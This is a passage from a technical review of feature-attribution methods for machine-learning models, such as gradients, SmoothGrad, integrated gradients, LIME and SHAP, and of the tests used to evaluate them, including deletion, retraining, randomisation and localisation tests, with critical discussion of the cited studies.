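With many features, random directions are a practical way to find such omissions. A short step in each direction gives an observed slope to compare with the predicted one. The average squared difference between the two slopes, multiplied by the number of features, estimates the squared length of the whole gradient error. With fifty directions, or 100 queries, the standard error of this estimate is about 20 per cent or less, however many features there are. The outputs have to be precise, though, because the change along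 a typical random direction shrinks as the number of features grows.

### Repeated fits and the bandwidth sweep

Refitting the surrogate to new samples shows how much its slopes depend on which inputs were queried. How closely the surrogate matches the model's outputs is a poor guide to that dependence. In another experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census records, fitting each linear surrogate to 1,500 records resampled from the 150 training records closest to the input. When the surrogates were refitted to a second draw from the same records, the average held-out error stayed at 0.00642, but the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 8 per cent of cases.

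Burger then shuffled each feature's values separately among the sampled records, which breaks the correlations between features. The top feature now differed from the original in 20.4 per cent of cases, while the error rose only to 0.00656. Some of these changes may matter little because two features were nearly tied. An analyst can identify such cases by reporting the spread of each slope along with the ranking. A Gaussian process gives this spread from a single fit, if its kernel is right.

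Repeated fits cannot reveal an error they all share, such as one caused by an unsuitable bandwidth, so the analyst also varies the bandwidth. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, did this for a neural network trained on half-moons, fitting logistic surrogates to points drawn from discs of different sizes around one input. The first feature's coefficient was positive at the largest radius and negative at smaller ones. The sign still changed when they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, with 200 points each, to separate this trend from sampling variation.

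According to Poyiadzi and colleagues, a narrower region allows a simpler or more accurate surrogate, but the explanation then covers fewer inputs. They call this range of inputs coverage, and prefer it to be wider when accuracy and simplicity are equal. A change of sign between the narrow and wide surrogates means that the answer differs for small and large steps, and a reader should see both.

For a smooth model, the slopes converge as the neighbourhood narrows. *Adaptive Interpolation Strategies in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2015) cites a bound for a linear fit through a minimal set of points: if the model's gradient changes at a limited rate, the gradient error is at most proportional to the radius of the set. *Gradient and Hessian approximations in Derivative Free Optimization* (2020) proves that with mirrored points the bound is proportional to the radius squared, if the second derivatives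 also change at a limited rate. The lender's probability follows the second pattern. At noise scales of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the income slope is 0.347, 0.381 and 0.390. The second change is about a quarter of the first, which points to a limit of 0.393, the exact slope.

The slopes for the lender's published decisions do not settle in this way, because they shrink to almost nothing as the noise narrows.

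### The completeness residual

Integrated gradients computed on a surrogate should sum to the *model's* output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The difference between that sum and the change in the model's output is the completeness residual. Sarpong and Commey list it among the measures of how well an attribution reflects a model.

Integrated gradients computed on a surrogate sum to the change in the surrogate's output between the baseline and the input. The residual, which is the gap between this sum and the change in the model's output, therefore depends only on the surrogate's errors at those two endpoints and any numerical error from the integration. Checking it takes only two model queries and quickly reveals oversmoothing. But a Gaussian process fitted to noise-free queries at both endpoints has a residual of zero, whatever its slopes are in between.

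A surrogate can match the model along the entire path and still divide the total wrongly among the features. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the lender's score 2x₁ − x₂ rises steadily from 0 to 1, and so does the surrogate 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which gives debt the wrong sign. So although a large residual is a useful warning, a small one is little evidence that the attributions to individual features are correct.

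### Trials on a model with a known gradient

The last test runs the whole procedure on a differentiable model. The analyst can compute this model's gradient but withholds it from the surrogate. A linear model is the simplest choice. Han and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries, then explained 100 predictions. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the model's weights. LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods returned the weights multiplied by the input.

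They count this against the second group and recommend the first for continuous data. That goes too far, since a weight times an input is the correct contribution relative to zero. The trial does catch the common mistake of reading one kind of method's output as if it were the other's.

However, a linear model is too easy a test of the bandwidth, because its slopes are the same at every width. A better stand-in is a neural network trained on the real model's outputs, with a similar number of features and similar curvature. The analyst can then split the surrogate's error into two parts. The gap between the network's exact gradient and the average of that gradient over the neighbourhood is due to smoothing, and the gap between that average and the surrogate's slope is due to sampling or a poor fit. More queries reduce only the second part. The test can't rule out ripples in the real model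 that the stand-in lacks.

### Smoother explanations and fidelity

Smoothing often makes an explanation easier to read but somewhat less faithful to the point gradient. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both effects for image networks. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the model and the surrogate, summed over the training data. In terms of frequencies, the gap weights each component of the difference in outputs by its frequency squared. As in the ripple problem, a component with a thousand times the frequency counts a million times as much.

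Most explanation methods never build their surrogate explicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the gap indirectly. They computed the average spatial frequency of each explanation image, which is high for grainy images, and took the difference between this value and the plain gradient's. The table gives averages over 1,000 photographs, multiplied by 10,000, for a convolutional network with ordinary ReLU units and for one trained with a smooth version of ReLU.

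| Explanation | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: difference | Smooth units: frequency | Smooth units: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The smooth network's plain gradient was less grainy than SmoothGrad's explanation of the ReLU network. This is good evidence that much of the graininess comes from the network rather than the explanation method. The finding is useful to someone about to train a model, but not to someone who has to explain an existing one.

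The substitute is a weak measure of fidelity. Two images can be equally grainy but highlight entirely different pixels, and integrated gradients scores close to zero even though it doesn't estimate the point gradient. Shifting an image also leaves the measure unchanged, which is a fault in a test of fidelity because a shifted explanation highlights the wrong part of the photograph. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance as an advantage.

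Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user set the balance. Their method chooses an explanation E(x) for every input x by minimising a weighted sum of three penalties:

- faithfulness: the squared difference between E(x) and the model's gradient at x
- robustness: the squared difference between the explanations of similar inputs
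- smoothness: the squared difference between the values given to similar features, such as neighbouring pixels

Minimizing the total penalty is provably equivalent to Gaussian process regression in the limit of many sampled inputs. The model's gradients serve as noisy observations of E, and the kernel encodes the other two penalties. The most probable function under the posterior is the one with the lowest total penalty.

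Their tests on simple functions also show that widening SmoothGrad's noise does not always improve robustness. For the sum of cubed features, it reduced faithfulness without affecting robustness, because smoothing turns the slope of x³ from 3x² into 3x² + 3σ², which shifts every explanation equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. For the sum of exponentials, it made both faithfulness and robustness worse. Smoothing multiplies the slope of eˣ by e^(σ²/2), so at σ = 1 every slope, and every difference between slopes, grows by 65 per cent. The slope of sin x shrinks by 39 per cent at the same σ, so its explanations do become more alike.

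The method needs the model's gradients. An analyst with only query access could supply a surrogate's gradients instead, but the faithfulness penalty would then measure agreement with the surrogate. The analyst would still need to test the surrogate against the model first.

### Deletion tests

Published comparisons of attribution methods rely mostly on deletion tests, which don't require knowing the model's gradient. The tester ranks the features by attribution, replaces them in that order, and records the model's output after each replacement. A steep early fall suggests the top features mattered. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses a typical protocol for photographs, replacing pixels in 100 steps with the average colour of the training images and measuring the area under the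 curve of the class probability. It also replaces 100 random subsets of the input values, each containing about 5 per cent of them, and correlates the drops in output with the summed attributions of the replaced values.

A common check compares the attribution ranking with a random one. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) did this for 30 sales series. Hiding inputs in order of attribution degraded the forecasts faster than hiding them at random, by an average of 0.217 (p = 0.00003), and the corresponding gap for insertion was 0.271 (p = 0.003). These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but a surrogate with badly wrong slopes could still rank inputs better than random ordering does.

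Deletion curves depend only on the order of the features, so slopes of (2, −1) and (20, −1) get the same score. Deletion also makes a large change to each feature it replaces, while a gradient describes the effect of a small change. In one of the GEEX comparisons, SmoothGrad scored below random order even though it averages the network's true gradients. A low deletion score is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate's slopes are wrong.

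The choice of replacement can determine which attribution method does best for neural networks, as it does for linear models. Han and colleagues altered the features ranked *least* important by each method in a life-expectancy network. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. Each group of methods did best on the kind of change it was designed to describe. LIME, integrated gradients and the other methods that measure contributions did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added instead.

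Replacing pixels, like filling in regions in LIME, makes a photograph unlike the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because of the strange pattern rather than the missing content. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly, and evaluates the results with two kinds of replacement because the scores depend on which kind is used. When a method optimises these curves directly, a high score is mostly evidence that the optimisation worked.

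### Retraining tests

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the data set, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a large loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried the information. For many popular attribution methods, removing the top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels.

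*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this result to the signs of the attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive values first and leaves the negative ones. For example, a vertical stroke may be strong evidence for a handwritten 1 and also form part of a 7. ROAR removes the stroke from the 1s, where its attribution is high, but keeps it in the 7s, where its attribution is negative because it favours 1. The stroke then appears only in 7s, so the new network learns to identify 7s by it.

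Their alternative, keep and retrain, removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking leads to *higher* accuracy. They compared the two tests with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Images | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Remove top (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
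| MNIST | Keep top (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Remove top | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep top | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 | Remove top | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10 | Keep top | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Every method looks worse than random in the first test and at least as good as random in the second. The sign explanation convincingly accounts for ROAR's failure, but the evidence that the new test ranks methods correctly is weaker. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to win, and they treat its win as support for the test, which is partly circular. Integrated gradients' lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is also within the variation between runs.

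Keeping pixels can leak the label too. Each attribution is for a particular class, so the position of the kept pixels may reveal that class even if their content does not. A method that kept a different patch of the image for each class would score almost perfectly without explaining anything about the original network.

Retraining from scratch is also slow, and it replaces the model that the attributions were meant to explain. Cai and colleagues reduce both problems by freezing the original network and retraining only its last layer on a tenth of the data, which was about 100 times faster than full retraining. On SwinT, a large image network, integrated gradients then did no better than random order, while a version averaged over noisy paths did better. They suggest that the gradient may be saturated along most of the straight path, or that the effects of different pixels cancel. For example,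 (x₁ − x₂)² and its gradient are zero all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features receive zero attribution.

Someone with only query access to a model cannot retrain it or freeze its layers. They could retrain a substitute, but its accuracy would show whether the selected features carry information about the label, not whether the queried model uses them.

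## What an attribution does and does not show

Even an exact gradient supports fewer conclusions than people often draw from it. The lender's applicant at (1, 1) has a 0.731 probability of approval, with a gradient of (0.393, −0.197). A reader might take the income slope as evidence for any of these claims:

- Response: if the form showed slightly more income, the model would return a higher probability.
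- Contribution: this applicant's income is part of the reason that the probability is 0.731.
- Real-world effect: if the applicant earned more, the lender would be more likely to approve the loan.

Only the claim about response follows directly from the derivative. A derivative is the rate at which the output changes with the input, so raising the income on the form by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.0039.

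A feature's contribution depends on the baseline. The point (1, 1) is also the typical applicant, and with that applicant as the baseline, both features contribute zero at this point even though both slopes are non-zero.

The real-world effect of changing a feature depends on what else changes with it. Suppose the applicant takes a course that raises their income by 0.1, and pays for it with a loan that adds 0.3 to their debt. The score falls from 1 to 0.9 and the probability falls to 0.711. The gradient predicts this fall well once both changes are known, but it doesn't show that debt would rise with income. Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient methods measure associations, which become causal effects only under assumptions that few studies state. They are right about real-world effects, but the warning is too cautious about effects on the model's output, because entering a different income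 in the form is an intervention, and the gradient gives its approximate effect when the change is small.

Evidence about the world has to come from outside the model. In the mutagenicity study, it came from chemists, who had already identified the toxic substructures. A ranking of features may not even hold for another model of the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can order every pair of features while being both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models.

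### The case for gradients

Potyka and colleagues argue that the gradient should be the method of choice for differentiable classifiers with continuous features. Their condition on signs, described earlier, restricts only non-zero scores, so a method that gives every feature a score of zero meets it. They therefore define a strong version, in which a feature can score zero only if it has no effect on the classifier's output near the input.

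No method can always meet the strong version. Their example is a classifier that flags unusual values in either direction, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x²)). At x = 0, the probability rises whichever way x moves, so a positive, negative or zero score would be wrong. They also state that the gradient meets the strong version whenever the output strictly rises or falls with each feature, but there are exceptions. If x³ replaces x², the probability always rises with x, but its slope at 0 is zero.

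For the size of the scores, they require the list of scores s to predict small changes:

f(x + h) = f(x) + s · h + e(h)

where h is the list of changes to the features and the error e(h) shrinks faster than the length of h. The gradient is the only list that satisfies this. If s and t both did, subtracting one equation from the other would leave (s − t) · h equal to an error that shrinks faster than h. Taking h along s − t shows that this is possible only if s = t.

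The requirement is also the textbook definition of differentiability, so the theorem proves that anyone who wants scores to predict small changes must use the gradient. It does not prove that scores should predict small changes. For the applicant at (5, 1), integrated gradients from (0, 0) gave income a contribution of 0.555. This contribution was not meant as a slope, and a reader who used it as one would predict that 0.1 more income raises the probability by 0.056, when the true rise is 0.00002.

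The experiments have the same limitation. Potyka and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three data sets and computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the model's weights.

| Data | Features | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.272 |

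The gradient's perfect result was guaranteed, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its weights times a positive number. Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP often fails to reflect the true effect of features, though they acknowledge that what scores should represent is a philosophical question. However, SHAP estimates contributions, and an applicant with less debt than average should get a positive contribution from debt even though debt has a negative weight. The low correlations mostly show that contributions and slopes are different quantities.

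Confusion between the two may also explain some of the disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The theory also assumes continuous features. Potyka and colleagues blame the erratic gradients seen in image and text models on discrete data, such as whole-number pixel values. This can only be part of the explanation, because Mehrpanah and colleagues found much less grainy gradients on photographs when the network had smooth units.

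Their objection to judging surrogates by accuracy is more convincing. Suppose a credit model gives everyone in an ethnic group a low score, and most people in that group have low incomes. A surrogate that uses only income could match the model's outputs well, and its explanation would make the model look unbiased. Submitting the same application with only the group changed would expose the bias.

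### The impossibility theorem for contributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than guessing at questions about a model's response. The theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

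The user in the theorem wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its present value, for instance whether more income raises or lowers the output. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two answers. Let a be the chance of answering correctly in the worst case among models that rise, and b the same chance among models that fall. The theorem states that

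a + b ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves this, with ½ for each.

Two lenders who look only at income illustrate the proof. The first lender's probability of approval is 0.2 + 0.5x, where x is income. The second lender's is 0.2 + 0.75x up to an income of 0.8, and then falls by 0.5 per unit of income. Both probabilities are 0.2 at the baseline income of 0 and 0.7 for an applicant with an income of 1, so by completeness both attributions are 0.5. Yet earning more would raise this applicant's probability of approval with the first lender and lower it with the second.

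The general proof uses the same construction. For any model, there is another that behaves identically near the input but bends between there and the baseline, so that the total change in output equals any chosen number. If a model uses only one feature, that feature's attribution must equal the total change. Any two local behaviours can therefore have the same attribution. The construction requires only that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood where the two models match, and that the class of models includes functions that bend this way, as ReLU networks do.

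This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages. One of their families of models is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. With −0.8 and 0.8 as equally weighted baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 31 per cent of the models. They state that the share is at least a quarter whenever the average of x² over the baselines is between ½ and 1. That condition is not sufficient, because a single baseline at 0.8 meets it but gives a share of only 2 per cent. The attribution then averages slopes at points close to the input.

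They also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks per set and 20 inputs per network. They moved each feature by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the model's true response. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

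Some of this failure comes from taking a high positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. When the baseline is the average, the contribution of a below-average feature has the opposite sign to its slope, even in a linear model. This would help explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with the average as the baseline than with each feature's minimum, where this reversal cannot happen. Dividing each contribution by the feature's value minus its baseline value would fix the reversal, but not the problem of the two lenders.

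The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is 0.5 for the first lender and −0.5 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Their statement uses one distance for all models, which is valid only if the models share a limit on how sharply they curve. Otherwise a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it.

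Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties. However, completeness and linearity do not make the method informative about the model's response.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. For the two lenders, one query at an income of 1.1 is enough, because the first returns 0.75 and the second 0.65. The previous section's comparison of predicted and observed steps uses the same kind of query to check a surrogate's slope.

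A test with a guaranteed detection rate can require many queries. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and we want to know whether changing them by up to 5 per cent can alter the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, about 20,000 random queries detect such sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

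Checking a single feature is far easier. Under the same limit, three queries, at 0.015, 0.034 and 0.05 above the feature's present value, will detect any upward change that alters the output by 0.01. If the output changes by 0.01 at some value of the feature, it must also differ from the original at every value less than 0.01 away, and that range always includes one of the three points. An applicant who asks about one feature therefore doesn't need an attribution. Gradients and surrogates are more useful when there are many features and nobody yet knows which to ask about.

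### Scores that change while the probabilities do not

A claim about how a model responds to its input also depends on which output the analyst differentiates. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) concluded that logit gradients are meaningless on their own, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the gradients but not the probabilities. The earlier pair of loan networks is an example.

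Debt still lowers the probability of approval in the second of those networks, because each unit of debt raises the "approve" logit by 2 but the "refuse" logit by 3. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. It raises a class's score but lowers its probability, because it raises rival scores more.

It is puzzling that logit gradients usually look sensible if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. If e^(z_i), divided by a constant, is treated as the density of inputs belonging to class i, then the gradient of the log-density is the gradient of the logit z_i. Changing a photograph along that gradient makes it more typical of class i, according to the network. The features that make it more typical need not be the ones that distinguish class i from other classes.

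They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training one network to improve the match between its implicit model and the real images and another to worsen it. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least relevant and measured accuracy. The network with the improved match did better than the standard one, and the one with the worsened match did worst. The improved network's gradients also identified irrelevant pixels for the standard network better than the standard network's own gradients did. This supports their hypothesis, but it also shows that a map can score well on this test without describing the network under test.

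They advise avoiding logit gradients where possible, much as Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, and measuring deletion tests by the change in probability or accuracy.

Srinivas and Fleuret object that gradients of the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities, are also unreliable. One reason is the ripple problem from the previous section, where the remedy was to choose a step size that matters to the reader. The other is that the loss gradient almost vanishes for confident predictions, so noise can dominate it. Gradients of the log-odds don't shrink this way. The argument about shifted scores is therefore a good reason to avoid differentiating a single logit, but not to give up gradients.

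### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether attributions depend at all on what a network has learned (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). An edge detector uses no network, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps, so a convincing appearance is weak evidence that a map reflects what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of attribution methods. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the attribution maps before and after. The second trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. A method that explains what the network learned should produce different maps in both tests.

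| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed: the maps changed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU unit | Failed: the maps hardly changed with random weights |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Mixed: the signs changed but the picture remained |

In the mixed cases, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs of the attribution values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the input's own shape appears in the maps.

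Two later papers qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave backpropagated gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, but that the results depended on how the weights were randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome also depends on the data. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to favour that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, and the paper found no reason in these tests to prefer either.

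Passing the weight test shows only that a method's maps depend on the network's weights. A method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass easily, because it would produce completely different maps for every network. Failing is a good reason to doubt a method, and researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image network and took the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

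An analyst with only query access cannot randomise a model's weights, but can shuffle the model's stored answers among the queried points and refit the surrogate. If the explanations hardly change, they come from the arrangement of those points and not from the answers.

### Localisation in larger models

If larger networks learn more meaningful features, their attributions might fall more accurately on the relevant part of an image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested this with 11 networks of 7 to 303 million parameters and five attribution methods. The images were chest X-rays from two data sets and photographs of pets, and each data set included masks marking the infection, collapsed lung or animal.

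One score is the fraction of the k top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask. A useful baseline is a random ranking, which would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The table gives the scores for the plain gradient.

| Images | Random ranking | ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) | ResNet-101 (43 million) | ViT-L/16 (303 million) |
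|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 0.181 | 0.283 | 0.286 | 0.278 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.337 | 0.345 | 0.320 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.018 |

The gradient did only modestly better than chance, and network size made little difference. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests of the effect of size within a family of networks, across all methods and both scores. The largest network was significantly better than the others in 11 tests. In another 31, there were significant differences but smaller networks matched or beat the largest, and the remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most effects were small, even the significant ones. Pretraining on other images did not consistently improve localisation either, although it made the maps of one network, ResNet-50, depend more strongly on its weights.

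The evidence against a general benefit from size is good for networks of this kind. The low scores are harder to interpret, because a map can miss the marked region either when the network relies on something else in the image or when the attribution misrepresents a network that does use the region. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the collapsed-lung classifiers may use cues outside the marked areas, but also note that the masks cover only 1.4 per cent of the image on average, so small errors in position matter. Altering the marked region and querying the classifier again would directly test whether the network relies on it.

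### Whether people find model errors

A map that describes the model correctly may still not help anyone notice a fault. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, they tested whether its explanations helped people do so. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

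This is encouraging evidence that explanations can help viewers notice faults when the fault occupies a visible region and they can name it. But no comparison group saw the same predictions twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

In a 2020 study by Adebayo and others, participants judged image classifiers with the help of attributions. Some of the classifiers were deliberately defective, but participants generally failed to identify these from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right.

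Neither result necessarily holds for specialists. Cedro and Chlebus did not test their maps on users. They call for studies with radiologists because overlap with a mask does not measure whether an explanation improves a diagnosis. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so a user who receives an attribution from the model's owner has reason to check it with direct queries.
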